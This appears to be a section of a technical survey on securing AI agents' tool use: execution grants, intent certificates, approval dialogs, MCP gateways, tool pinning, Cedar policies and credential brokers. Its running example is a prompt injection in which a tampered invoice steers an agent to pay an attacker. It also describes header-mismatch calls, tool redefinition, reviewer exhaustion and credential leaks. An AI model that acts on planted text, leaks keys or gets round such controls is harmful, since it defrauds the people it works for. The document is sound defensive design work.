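### Execution grants

A payment has no equivalent of an open file, because the company's broker can't stop the bank's ledger from changing while it checks the balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the security company Havenlon address this problem in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They define EBL-Core, a conformance profile, which is a set of requirements that makers of different products could test their software against.

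EBL-Core separates the record of a decision from the authority to act on it. An *Execution Release Contract* records whether a policy engine allowed or denied one fully specified action, and why. A separate *Execution Grant* carries the authority to act, and software may issue it only after verifying a contract that allows the action. A company can therefore show the contract to an auditor without handing over the authority to act. The component that performs the action *redeems* the grant, meaning it checks the grant and uses it up.

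| Required in the contract | For the €480 payment |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the intent and of the exact action | The clerk's request in structured form, and the payment with every detail settled |
| Scope of the authority | Payments from this one company account |
| Versions of the root and operational policies | The company's fixed limits, and everyday rules that can only tighten them |
| Hashes of the required and the supplied evidence | The rule that a payee must be on record, and the register entry that satisfies it |
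| Hash of the context, and the time of the decision | The account's balance and status at that moment |
| Decision, reason and hash of the derivation | "Allow", with the steps that led to it |
| Validity interval, issuer and single-use number | Ten minutes from now, the company's policy engine, and a fresh number |

The contract also includes version numbers for its format and a hash of all the inputs. A person's approval counts as evidence here. The policy engine classifies each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence satisfies the requirement.

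Wu and colleagues give the example of a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency. The transfer requires evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the balance is sufficient and that enough people have approved. If the agent replaces the recipient Alice with Bob after the decision, the hash of the action changes and the grant can't be redeemed. Redemption also fails if either policy has a new version, even a stricter one.

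A redemption that succeeds must do two things at once:

⟨ISSUED, s⟩ → ⟨CONSUMED, Δ(s, x)⟩

Here, s is the state of the accounts and Δ(s, x) is their state after action x. Checking validity, changing the grant from "issued" to "consumed" and making the transfer must form one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check that the single-use number is unused, and the transfer would happen twice.

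Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation of the transfer example. It matched the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases, which included malformed requests, policy violations and expired evidence, and in 15 checks on altered or reused contracts and grants. In 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem one grant, and exactly one request succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, they sent a revocation and a redemption at the same time, and no transfer took place after a revocation.

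These results are stronger evidence for the logic than for any deployment. The test ran in one Python program, where a single lock could cover both the grant and the simulated transfer. A real transfer happens in the bank's system, which the company's lock does not cover. The bank would have to take part, for example by accepting a payment only if the account's state still matches the one in the request. The part that decides and the part that verifies also share the code for canonical forms, so both could miss an error in it. Wu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the two parts are independent implementations.

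Binding can also be too strict. The context in the worked example includes the ledger's version number, and the basic profile requires the same context at redemption. On a busy account, any unrelated payment made in the meantime would invalidate the grant. The policy engine could presumably decide again without asking anyone, since the approval record refers to the transfer rather than to the ledger. But a company would do better to limit the context to the facts its decision depends on.

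### Intent certificates and proofs

An Execution Grant requires the agent to have settled every detail. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes an *intent certificate* that is created before the agent has made a plan. A gateway derives the certificate from the user's authenticated message and ignores attachments, so the tampered invoice cannot contribute to it. From "pay this supplier's €480 invoice", the gateway might derive permission for one payment of at most €480 to that supplier. It then hides tools that the request doesn't need and checks each proposed call against the limits.

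A certificate C for a request u is valid at time t if

Valid(C, u, t) = (h = H(u)) ∧ BindOk(b) ∧ VersionOk(v) ∧ (t < τ) ∧ ¬Revoked(C)

The hash h must match the request, b must match the user, agent and session, and v must match the current versions of the policy and the tool list. The last two conditions require that the certificate has neither reached its expiry time τ nor been revoked. Zhu and Wang's prototype does not yet bind the session or the policy and tool-list versions. The formula also does not count earlier uses, so a second payment of €480 would pass, and another part of the gateway has to catch the repeat.

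The certificate can never permit more than the company's standing policy does, because a call has to satisfy both. It is less certain to keep the agent within the clerk's request, because that depends on the gateway having understood the request and on its estimate of each tool's effects leaving nothing out. In 306 trials with language models, no unsafe action was completed under the combined system. The system did accept unsafe proposals, at measured rates of about 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that it did not execute.

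For risky actions, Zhu and Wang combine the certificate with a bound check. If a user asks the agent to delete one named record, the gateway first calculates what the deletion would affect and binds a hash of that result to the request. If the request is later changed to name a different record, the hash no longer matches.

*Proof-carrying agent actions* require the sender to justify each action. The idea comes from proof-carrying authorisation, in which a requester supplies credentials and a logical argument that the policy permits the request, and the receiver only has to verify the argument. In the version for agents that Wu and colleagues describe, a certificate travels with the action from one system to another. This suits a payment that crosses several companies, because the receiver doesn't need to trust the sender's policy engine. But the same proof would still be valid if the payment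 were submitted twice, and Wu and colleagues leave single use and revocation to other components. And if an attacker has altered the supplier register, a valid proof can be based on the wrong account number.

### What the person sees

Binding guarantees only that the action carried out is the one in the approved description. If the description already contains the attacker's account number and the clerk approves it, the company will pay the attacker €480, even if the approval covers only that amount, can be used only once and expires after ten minutes.

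The clerk may have had no chance to notice the error. A dialog that reads "Pay €480 to your supplier for invoice 2291?" leaves out the only detail that is wrong, although the signed hash covers it. Commey cites a July 2026 case in which six coding assistants wrote through symbolic links to files outside the project. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so users saw what looked like a harmless project file.

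ZTAC shows the reviewer the resolved operation, so a request to read `config.txt` appears as a request to read `.env` if `config.txt` links to that file. This prevents one kind of deception, but others remain. For a file write, the summary includes a hash of the new contents, which software can use but a person can't use to judge whether the contents are harmful. The reviewer also sees the agent's own explanation of its purpose, which an attacker who controls the agent can write.

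A better payment dialog would take its text from the canonical form, not from the agent, and put the unusual part first: "This account is not the one on record for this supplier." Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system show the limits of what the user is approving and record the approved version so that later checks enforce it. They also want the request to explain what additional access it would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

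### When people approve too much

Even a good approval dialog fails if the user has stopped reading it. ZTAC required approval 8 times in 46 ordinary operations, or about once every six operations. At that rate, an agent that performs 300 operations a day would interrupt its user about 50 times.

Commey did not study whether reviewers tire or how accurately they judge, but ZTAC's results depend on their judgment. Besides the two attacks that succeeded, ZTAC held 14 for review, and the evaluation counts these as contained because the reviewer never acted on them. In the test of ordinary work, a simulated reviewer approved every request. ZTAC can therefore achieve its good scores for both security and usefulness only if the reviewer always distinguishes attacks from ordinary requests. If the reviewer approves everything, as many as 16 of the 74 attacks might succeed.

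Users who find the approval prompts unbearable may turn them off. According to Rashidi, the developers of YoloFS, a file system for agents, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and putting up with constant requests for approval. An attacker can also exhaust reviewers deliberately by generating plausible drafts. Zhu and Wang include this attack in their threat model and recommend limiting how many drafts an agent may submit. Their trials suggest that some of these drafts would go beyond the user's request.

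One response is to ask for approval less often. Zhou and Zhang suggest that tool calls that carry out one decision should share one approval, and that an approval should stay valid while its conditions hold. The system would then ask only when the agent needs more authority or when an ambiguity affects whether an action is permitted. They also describe systems where users write lasting rules about which consequences to allow, refuse or ask about.

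A reusable approval leaves some fields open, and an attacker can vary them. For supplier invoices, a sensible rule might fix the account number and allow any amount up to €500, with a monthly limit. An attacker who tampers with an invoice could then inflate the bill, but the money would still go to the supplier, and the company could reclaim the excess. Fixing the amount and leaving the account open would be much worse, even though it might save just as many approval prompts. EBL-Core's basic profile allows neither rule, because each of its grants covers exactly one action.

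Another response is to change what people review. YoloFS stages an agent's file changes so that the user can inspect them together and undo mistakes. The user reviews the actual changes once instead of answering many small questions about commands. This works for files because nobody outside has seen the changes yet. A payment or an email needs approval before it is sent, so the reviewer's attention is best reserved for those actions.

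## What can a gateway in front of tool servers and APIs check?

A local broker protects one machine. If employees run several agents on hundreds of laptops and in the cloud, the company has to install a broker on each machine and keep its rules current. A *tool gateway* is a network proxy that receives the tool calls of all these agents and checks each one before forwarding it to a tool server or an API, the interface through which programs use a service. The company then has one set of rules and one log, stored on a machine where the agents can't edit them.

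However, the gateway usually doesn't receive the clerk's request or the invoice, so someone has to specify which accounts are acceptable.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the clerk's agent sends its €480 payment call to such a gateway. A thorough gateway would handle it like this:

1. It authenticates the caller by checking that the access token is genuine, has not expired and names this gateway as its destination.
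2. It identifies the person behind the call, here the clerk.
3. It looks up `make_payment` in its register of tools and finds the server that offers it.
4. It validates the arguments against the tool's schema. A payment without a currency fails here.
5. It evaluates the policy, using the agent, the person, the tool and the arguments.
6. If the policy allows the call, it forwards it to the tool server, with a credential that the agent never holds.
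7. It inspects the response before returning it to the agent.
8. It logs the call, the decision and the outcome.

The attacker's account number passes the first four steps because the token is genuine, the clerk is real and the number is well formed, so only the policy can stop it.

The July 2026 revision of MCP made this sequence easier to run. Previously, a server could open a session and tie later requests to it. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed these sessions, so each request now carries everything a server needs to handle it. But the protocol no longer links the payment to the earlier call that read the invoice, so a gateway that enforces rules about the history of calls has to track which calls belong together.

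### How an ordinary API gateway differs

Companies have long put gateways in front of their web services to check tokens, limit request rates and route traffic. With a conventional service, the web address and method often show the operation, as in `DELETE /invoices/2291`. MCP sends every call to one address with the same method, so the operation is specified in the message body.

The new headers help an ordinary gateway up to a point. Besides the tool's name, a server can have individual arguments copied into headers, under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). If the payment tool's author marked the account number for copying, a gateway could compare it with a list without opening the body. The trouble is that the sender writes both copies:

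```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_invoice

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "make_payment", "arguments": { ... } }
}
```

If a call's headers describe a harmless read but its body requests a payment, a gateway that reads only the headers lets the call through, and the tool server may then make the payment. The protocol requires any server that processes the body to reject such a mismatch, so the attack works only if the server's developers left out that check. In *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, Posta (2026) shows the open-source gateway agentgateway, whose blog he writes for, rejecting a mismatched call before it reaches any server.

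Posta imagines a prompt-injected agent sending a request whose header and body don't match. In a normal harness, ordinary code fills in both from the same tool call, so the agent would need a command line or some other way to write its own web requests.

An ordinary gateway that can parse message bodies could make the same comparison, but it would still need several functions specific to MCP. Posta lists, among other things, removing forbidden tools from the list that a server returns, merging the lists of several servers under one address, and sending each call back to the server that provides the tool. The gateway would also need to refuse calls with an MCP error message, because an agent can read one and try something else, whereas many clients treat a bare "403 Forbidden" as a failed connection and give up.

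### Tokens for one server only

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out rules for servers that agents reach over the web. Servers that the harness starts on its own machine should take their credentials from that machine's environment instead. The rules build on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account with another. For the clerk's agent, the process goes roughly as follows:

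1. The harness contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and indicates where to get one and which scopes the request needs.
2. The harness opens a browser, where the clerk logs in and consents. The harness's request names the server that the token is for.
3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, normally with its own identity attached. The harness compares this identity with the one it recorded at the start.
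4. The harness exchanges the code for a token, and proves in doing so that it is the program that began the login.
5. It attaches the token to every request, and the server checks each time that the token is for that server.

The comparison in the third step defends against a *mix-up attack*, in which a malicious authorisation server gets the harness to send it a code that an honest server issued. The July revision made the comparison compulsory for harnesses but only recommends that authorisation servers send their identity. If a server neither sends its identity nor announces that it will, the harness proceeds without the comparison. Most of the other rules are older, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that the revision refined familiar OAuth practice without introducing fundamentally new concepts.

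When a token lacks a scope that a call needs, the server should name the missing scope. A harness acting for a person should then request a token with both the old scopes and the new one. A refused call can therefore lead to a consent screen, where that person may approve the request out of habit.

A server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. The strictest rule, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), is that a server must not forward a token it received from the client to another service. If the tool server needs to call the bank, it must use a separate token issued by the bank's authorisation server. The same applies to a gateway, since it acts as an MCP server towards the agents.

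If the tool server forwarded the clerk's token anyway and the bank accepted it, anyone who stole the token could use it directly with the bank and bypass the gateway's policy. WorkOS, which sells authentication software, adds that the logs would no longer clearly show which client performed an action.

### Checking the person and the agent

A valid token may identify the person, the agent or only the last program that passed the request along. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, faced this problem when it built a gateway for its employees and their agents. The account and figures in Snap's *MCP Gateway* are the company's own.

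In one early test, a tool server that had worked on an engineer's machine failed when Snap connected it to the central gateway. The receiving service refused the call because it came from the tool server's account, not the engineer's. In another test, an agent on a remote machine proposed a code change for an engineer, but the proposal appeared under the name of the agent's app. In both cases, each program authenticated itself to the next one, but the engineer's identity was not passed along.

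Snap was lucky that the first of these calls failed. If the shared account had been allowed more access than the engineer, the call would have succeeded, and the tool server would have become a confused deputy. Similarly, an intern could ask an invoice agent for a payment that the intern isn't allowed to make.

Snap's rule is that when an agent acts for a person, a call to a restricted tool must be allowed for both. If P is the set of calls the person may make and A the set the agent may make, the gateway forwards only calls in

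P ∩ A

To apply the rule, the gateway needs trustworthy evidence of who is making each request. When an employee messages Casper, Snap's in-house agent, on Slack, software verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender. It then obtains an *Agent Attestation Token* that names both the employee and the agent. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester. The gateway reads the token, checks both parties with an authorisation service, and forwards the token with the call so that internal services can identify them too.

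Half of the check covers the agent's permissions, which are read-only when the agent is registered. Adding a destructive tool requires approval from both the agent's team and the tool's owner.

Snap's gateway serves more than 60 tool servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, people and Casper made about 1.6 million calls through it, and automated workloads under service accounts made several million more. These figures are good evidence that one company can run a joint check at scale, but they don't measure how many harmful calls the gateway stopped.

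Snap's internal services receive the same token that the agent presented to the gateway, which may conflict with MCP's ban on passing tokens through. This may be acceptable if the token only identifies the caller and does not grant access. For outside services such as Jira, a separate system adds the employee's own credentials.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes the same intersection using a standard OAuth exchange, in which the gateway swaps the user's token for a narrower one that names both user and agent. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes a similar arrangement that also gives each tool a risk level. "Critical" tools include those that merge code or delete records in bulk. Cloudflare's sample configuration puts sending an email one level lower, among "contained" changes such as adding a comment. That rating seems too lenient, since a sent email can't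 be taken back.

The joint check does not stop the invoice attack unless the clerk's or the agent's permissions restrict which accounts can be paid. Both may pay suppliers, so without such a restriction, both sets of permissions allow a payment to the attacker's account.

### Hidden tools and refused calls

A gateway can leave tools out of the list it sends to an agent, and a model is less likely to call a tool it never reads about. An agent with hundreds of tools to choose from is also more likely to choose the wrong one, according to Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*.

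But a tool call is just a message that names a tool, and an agent can name one that isn't on its list. The planted text might supply the name, or the model might guess it. The harness might also be using an old list, since servers can now specify how long a client may keep one. A gateway that filters the list but doesn't check each call would forward all of these calls.

The gateway therefore has to refuse the call as well. *Per-Role Tool Catalogs for Your MCP Server* (Davies, 2026) describes how Zuplo's gateway both hides tools and refuses calls to them. A direct call to a hidden tool gets a "not found" error and never reaches the server, and any tool the server adds later stays hidden until an administrator selects it. A gateway can also refuse calls to a tool without hiding it. In an example from WSO2, another gateway vendor, an agent with only a read permission can see the file-creation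 tool, but the gateway refuses to forward a call to it.

Vendors disagree about what a refusal should reveal. Posta prefers the reply "unknown tool", because "access denied" confirms to an attacker that the tool exists. But that reply also gives an honest agent less information, and the customer-service agents in FORGE's tests often did better when they received a reason for the refusal. For a company's own agents, explaining the refusal is probably more useful than hiding the tool.

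### Pinning a tool's description

When a company first connects a tool server, a reviewer may catch instructions planted in a tool's description. But the server's operator can change the description later, a threat Podala Narasimha lists as a "rug-pull redefinition".

*Pinning* detects the change. When a reviewer approves a tool, the gateway puts its name, description and argument schema into a canonical form and stores a hash:

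h = H(canon(name, description, schema))

Each time the gateway fetches the server's list, it recomputes the hash. If the result differs from h, the gateway withholds the new version and refuses calls to the tool until someone reviews the change. The gateway should fetch the list itself at intervals, because a malicious server could change a tool without announcing it. The hash should also cover everything else the harness uses, such as hints about whether a tool is destructive.

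The pin covers what the server publishes about a tool and nothing about the program that runs when an agent calls it.

| Change by the operator of the payment tool | Does the pin detect it? |
|---|---|
| A new sentence tells the model to copy each invoice into the reference field | Yes |
| The tool gains an optional `notes` argument | Yes |
| The server sends a copy of each payment to an outside address | No |
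| The server replaces the account number before calling the bank | No |
| The server's replies begin to contain planted instructions | No |

If the company runs the tool server, it can also pin a hash of the software, as Podala Narasimha does for the programs that run an agent's code. Any new version then needs approval. The company can't do this for a server that another firm runs, because it can't inspect the software there. Even pinned software can change its behaviour if it downloads settings or depends on an outside service.

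Pinning a tool definition doesn't help if the first version was already malicious. Microsoft's toolkit scans new definitions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of known tools, but this catches only the attacks it can recognise. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so a company with a thousand tools will have many harmless edits to review.

### A Cedar policy for the €480 payment

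Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules, and AWS uses it in its tool gateway. A rule for this supplier, adapted from the refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___make_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(the company's gateway)"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
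  principal.getTag("username") == "accounts-clerk" &&
  context.input.account == "(the account on record)" &&
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 50000
};
```

The first part specifies who may do what, and through which gateway. The second sets conditions on the caller's token and the arguments of the call. This tool takes the amount as a whole number of cents so that Cedar can compare it with a limit.

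When the agent proposes sending €480 to the attacker's account, the condition on the account fails and the rule doesn't match. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches, which is called *default deny*. An AWS policy engine with no rules denies every request, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, whereas Microsoft's evaluator with no rules allows every request.

A `forbid` rule takes precedence over any number of `permit` rules. AWS suggests using one as an emergency stop:

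```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___make_payment",
  resource
);
```

Adding this rule stops all payments through the gateway, without anyone having to find and edit the rules that allow them. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because Cedar evaluates each one independently. An `unless` clause can exempt some requests from a `forbid` rule, but those requests still need a `permit`.

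Cedar evaluates each request independently, which makes the rules easy to reason about, but plain Cedar therefore can't limit the agent to one payment. A second payment of €480 passes too. AWS now also offers Dogwood, a language that accepts existing Cedar rules and lets rules also depend on earlier events in a session and on classifier scores, such as the score from a prompt-attack classifier.

A rule that checks a supplier's account number also needs a source for the correct number. AWS says a condition can use the caller's token, the tool's arguments and details such as the time of day. A company with several hundred suppliers would probably generate the rules from its supplier register and update them whenever a supplier changes banks. Anyone who can edit the register could then change the rules.

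AWS recommends trying new rules in *log-only* mode first. According to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the engine in this mode evaluates each call and records whether it would have allowed the call, but doesn't enforce the decision. If the planted instruction succeeds during the trial, the attacker will still get the €480, even though the log will correctly record a denial. A trial on ordinary traffic is also better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose, because most weeks contain few or no attacks.

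In AWS's refund example, the stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A trial could reveal a small error like this. AWS can also generate rules from plain English and use automated reasoning to look for ones that allow too much, allow too little or can never match, but that check can't determine which limit the company meant.

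### Filtering what comes back

Inspecting a response can't undo the call that produced it. If a payment tool reports success, the bank already has the order. Filtering responses is more useful for tools that read data, because their responses can influence the agent's next calls.

In the example, the gateway could examine the invoice text before the model receives it. Microsoft's toolkit checks responses against content rules to catch planted instructions and leaked data. A classifier may recognise a sentence that tells the reader to use a new bank account, but there is no such sentence to detect if the attacker has only replaced the number in the payment box.

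With a narrower filter, the gateway could return only the supplier's name, the amount and the reference. This requires no judgement about the text. The agent would then have to take the account number from the supplier register. This approach works for documents with known fields, but not when an agent has to read and summarise whole emails.

A tool server can also return a question instead of a result, such as whether to delete three files. The harness collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. The gateway should apply its policy again to this second call, because the arguments could differ from those in the first. It should also check the question, because a malicious server could request a password.

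### What happens behind the gateway

The main criticism of tool gateways is that they can check the message but not what the tool server will do with it. MCP's documentation has an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query. A gateway can check that the region is permitted and that the query is text. Whether the query reads one row or empties a table depends on the query language and on the database, which may run stored programs that the gateway has not inspected. The payment tool has the same problem in a milder form, because its server may make a mistake when it translates an approved call into an order to the bank.

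InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need enforcement beyond the gateway, and proposes further layers for safe execution, management infrastructure, outbound trust and semantic integrity. Defenders of gateways can accept most of this, because a gateway is a good place to check identities and arguments, and the system that carries out the action can enforce limits on the result.

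Podala Narasimha describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's programs across many machines. An agent might have a legitimate tool for changing how many copies of a program run, and planted text might lead it to set the number to zero. In this design, Kubernetes itself refuses any request from an agent's account to delete a program or reduce it to zero copies. Because Kubernetes does the checking, the rule applies even if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design resists attacks.

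The sample rule also matches only requests from accounts in a group called `agents`. In the same design, however, agents can't reach Kubernetes directly. Tool servers make the changes with their own credentials or, optionally, in the name of the human user. The rule would not apply to requests made in the user's name or by a tool server whose account is outside the group. An operator who adds this kind of control needs to test it with a call that starts at the agent and goes through the tool server.

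## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

A tool gateway can refuse the payment to the attacker's account, but an agent that has the bank token can bypass the gateway. A *credential broker* prevents this by holding the token and using it on the agent's behalf.

### What a leaked key allows

Developers usually give an agent its keys through environment variables or configuration files. The agent and every program it starts can read those keys. Text planted in the invoice could get the agent to put the bank token in an email. Posta warns in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that an agent may also pass on a key without any attack, because doing so seems to help with its task.

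Most of these keys are bearer credentials, so a thief can use them from any machine, with their full authority, until someone revokes them. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement *authorization by exposure*, because the company enables an action by handing over a reusable secret.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack through Nx, a tool for building software. Malicious versions of the package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used AI coding tools already installed there to search for secrets. The paper also cites the company Astrix Security, which found that 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers rely on static keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% use OAuth.

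A broker can insert the key into requests that the agent has written, exchange its authority for a short-lived token, or carry out the operation itself. These designs give the agent less and less control over how the key is used, roughly in that order.

### Replacing a placeholder

In the simplest design, the agent gets a *placeholder*, a made-up string where the key would normally be. A proxy replaces it with the real key when a request matches a rule. The rule below adapts an example in fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation of an open-source tool, to the clerk's bank:

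```toml
[proxy]
egress = "strict"

[[proxy.rules]]
secret = "BANK_TOKEN"
domain = "api.bank.example"
header = "authorization"
methods = ["POST"]
paths = ["/payments"]
```

The agent writes its payment request as usual:

```http
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.bank.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a

{ "account": "...", "amount": "480.00", "reference": "Invoice 2291" }
```

The request then reaches the bank as follows:

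1. Before starting the agent, fnox fetches the real token from a password manager and puts the placeholder in the agent's `BANK_TOKEN` variable.
2. Standard environment variables direct the agent's request to a proxy on the same machine, which decrypts it.
3. The proxy checks a password created for this session, verifies the bank's certificate, and compares the domain, method, path and header with the rule.
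4. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. If the bank's reply contains the real token, the proxy replaces it with the placeholder before the agent receives the reply.

If the agent emails its `BANK_TOKEN` to an attacker, the attacker gets a placeholder that the bank won't accept. If a program ignores the proxy settings and connects directly to the bank, the bank receives only the placeholder. The `strict` setting also makes the proxy refuse connections to hosts without a rule, unless the operator has listed them as exceptions.

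But the rule doesn't cover the request's body, which contains the account number, so the proxy would attach the real token even if the payment went to the attacker instead of the supplier.

Security also depends on where in a request the proxy replaces the placeholder. Suppose the secret is a token for a code-hosting site, and the proxy replaces the placeholder anywhere it appears. The agent could then post a public comment with the placeholder in it, and the published comment would contain the real token. fnox avoids this by changing only one header or query parameter per rule, and never the body or the path.

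### Echoed secrets, borrowed placeholders and signed requests

A service may repeat a credential in an error message or a redirect address. The usual remedy is to search each reply for the secret, as in the last step above. For a key sent in a query string, fnox also searches for its percent-encoded form, which web addresses use for special characters. The filter catches only secrets it has been given, in encodings it was built to check. If a rule lets the agent call a service's page for creating new API keys, the reply will contain a working key that the filter has no copy of, so operators should leave such pages out of the rules.

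Another program may also use the placeholder. The proxy's session password keeps out other users of a shared machine, but according to fnox, a program running as the same user can read the password from the agent's environment. Such a program, or the agent itself, could also run fnox's command for retrieving secrets. An optional sandbox for Linux and macOS limits the agent to connections through the proxy and hides common credential files, but it doesn't restrict programs outside the sandbox. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that uses the operating system to identify the process connecting to it and ties each permission to that connection.

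Substitution fails when a service requires a signature over the whole request. With many AWS services, for example, the client uses its secret key to sign the request's contents and never sends the key itself. If the agent signs with a placeholder, replacing the placeholder afterwards doesn't correct the signature, so the broker has to compute the signature itself.

A broker that signs whatever the agent submits would be nearly as dangerous as a leaked key. Yu and colleagues therefore require each signing permission to specify the exact message, the intended recipient and the context in which the signature is valid.

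### Minting a short-lived token

A broker can also use its authority to obtain a new, weaker credential for each task. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to do this, known as RFC 8693. For the invoice, the broker could send an authorisation server these values:

```text
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=(the clerk's token)
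subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=(the agent's token)
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience=(the bank's payment service)
scope=payments
```

The server checks both tokens and, if its policy allows the exchange, issues a new one with contents such as these:

```json
{
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-1" },
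  "aud": "(the bank's payment service)",
  "scope": "payments",
  "exp": "(five minutes from now)"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person, and `act` names the agent acting for them. The standard calls this *delegation*. It also permits *impersonation*, in which the new token names only the clerk, so the bank can't tell that an agent was involved. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a guide from a vendor of authorisation software, warns that the standard leaves out details that a secure exchange needs. For example, the company has to decide which agents may act for which employees.

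A thief can use the new token only for payments, and only for a few minutes. In that time the thief can still send money to their own account, because the scope `payments` doesn't restrict which account is paid. Some services also set a minimum lifetime, which is 900 seconds for the kind of temporary AWS credential used in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026).

The broker can give the new token to the agent, or keep it and attach it to outgoing requests. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) covers both options and separates the component that approves access from the one that delivers credentials. It is an individual proposal, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The March version expired on 30 September 2026.

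According to Posta, the preferred method in Hartman's draft is to give the agent a short-lived token, with the proxy as a fallback. Posta argues that most companies should start with the proxy, since a token in the agent's memory can still leak and most services don't check whether the sender is its rightful holder. Posta's employer sells such a proxy, but the argument is sound for services like GitHub, where anyone who obtains a personal access token can use it. A newer individual draft by Sweeney would bind delegation tokens to specific operations and keep the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents.

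Many outside services don't offer token exchange. A company's own login system can't issue a token for GitHub or Slack, because these services require the user to consent in a browser. Posta describes a gateway that refuses the agent's first call and returns a link. Once the user follows the link and consents, the gateway stores the resulting tokens under that user's name for later calls. A newer OAuth method lets the company's login system authorise such access centrally, but both sides have to support it, and the gateway still has to keep a token afterwards.

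### SUDP: approval that unlocks the secret

In the strictest designs, the agent never holds the token and cannot change a request once someone has approved it. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), by Yu and colleagues, has four roles. The *requester* is the agent, the *authorizer* is the clerk, the *custodian* is the broker that stores the bank token, and the *environment* is the bank.

The clerk first registers a *passkey*, a credential in a phone or laptop that signs a message after the user confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. A passkey can also turn a given random number, called a salt, into a secret value that nobody can compute without the passkey. The clerk's device derives a *wrapping key* W from that value and sends it to the custodian. The custodian encrypts its stored secrets M with a random key K, and then encrypts K with W:

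C = Enc(K, M)

L = Wrap(W, K)

It keeps C, the locked key L, the salt and the passkey's public key, and erases K and W. A thief who copies the custodian's disk therefore can't recover the bank token. A payment then works like this:

1. The agent sends the custodian a description o of the payment. It specifies the secret to use, the limits on the action, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how often it may be used.
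2. The custodian generates a random single-use value r and sends o, r and the salt to the clerk's device.
3. The device displays the payment, including the account number.
4. If the clerk approves, the device computes β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values together and the label is a fixed text for this purpose. The passkey signs β, producing the signature σ. In the same step, it turns the salt into the secret value, and the device derives W again.
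5. The device sends the custodian a grant G = (o, r, passkey ID, W, σ). It encrypts G all the way to the custodian, because anyone who obtained W and the stored data could decrypt the secrets.
6. The custodian marks r as used, whether or not the later checks succeed. It checks the expiry time and the party named to carry out the action, recomputes β from the o it received, and verifies the signature.
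7. The custodian unlocks K with W, decrypts M and selects the bank token.
8. It sends the payment to the bank and returns only the permitted result to the agent.

A broker with permanent access to its keys could pay without an approval if its checking code had a bug. SUDP's custodian can't decrypt the token until the clerk uses their passkey. The clerk can also approve repeated use until an expiry time, which suits frequent, low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. The custodian then presumably has to keep W for the whole period, which gives an attacker longer to steal it.

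Yu and colleagues define seven properties for a system of this kind:

| Property | Requirement for the bank token |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every payment traces back to an approval by the clerk |
| Operation binding | An approval for one payment can't release a different one |
| Use boundedness | Payments stay within the approved number of uses and expiry time |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent can't get the token |
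| Confidentiality under storage breach | A thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't get the token |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory during a payment can't get the token |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A token stolen in one period is useless in any other |

Six of these have pen-and-paper proofs under standard cryptographic assumptions. Protecting the custodian's memory requires special hardware, and forward secrecy also depends on the bank revoking old tokens. Nobody has yet checked the proofs with automated tools.

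The proofs about approval also assume that o contains every detail that matters, that the clerk's device displays it faithfully, and that the agent can't influence the request afterwards. If a developer leaves the account number out of o, the agent could change it after the clerk has approved.

In a test on one machine, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used a software imitation of a passkey, so it excludes the time a person takes to read and approve the payment. Yu and colleagues leave studying the burden of those approvals to future work.

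### CapSeal: permission for one type of request

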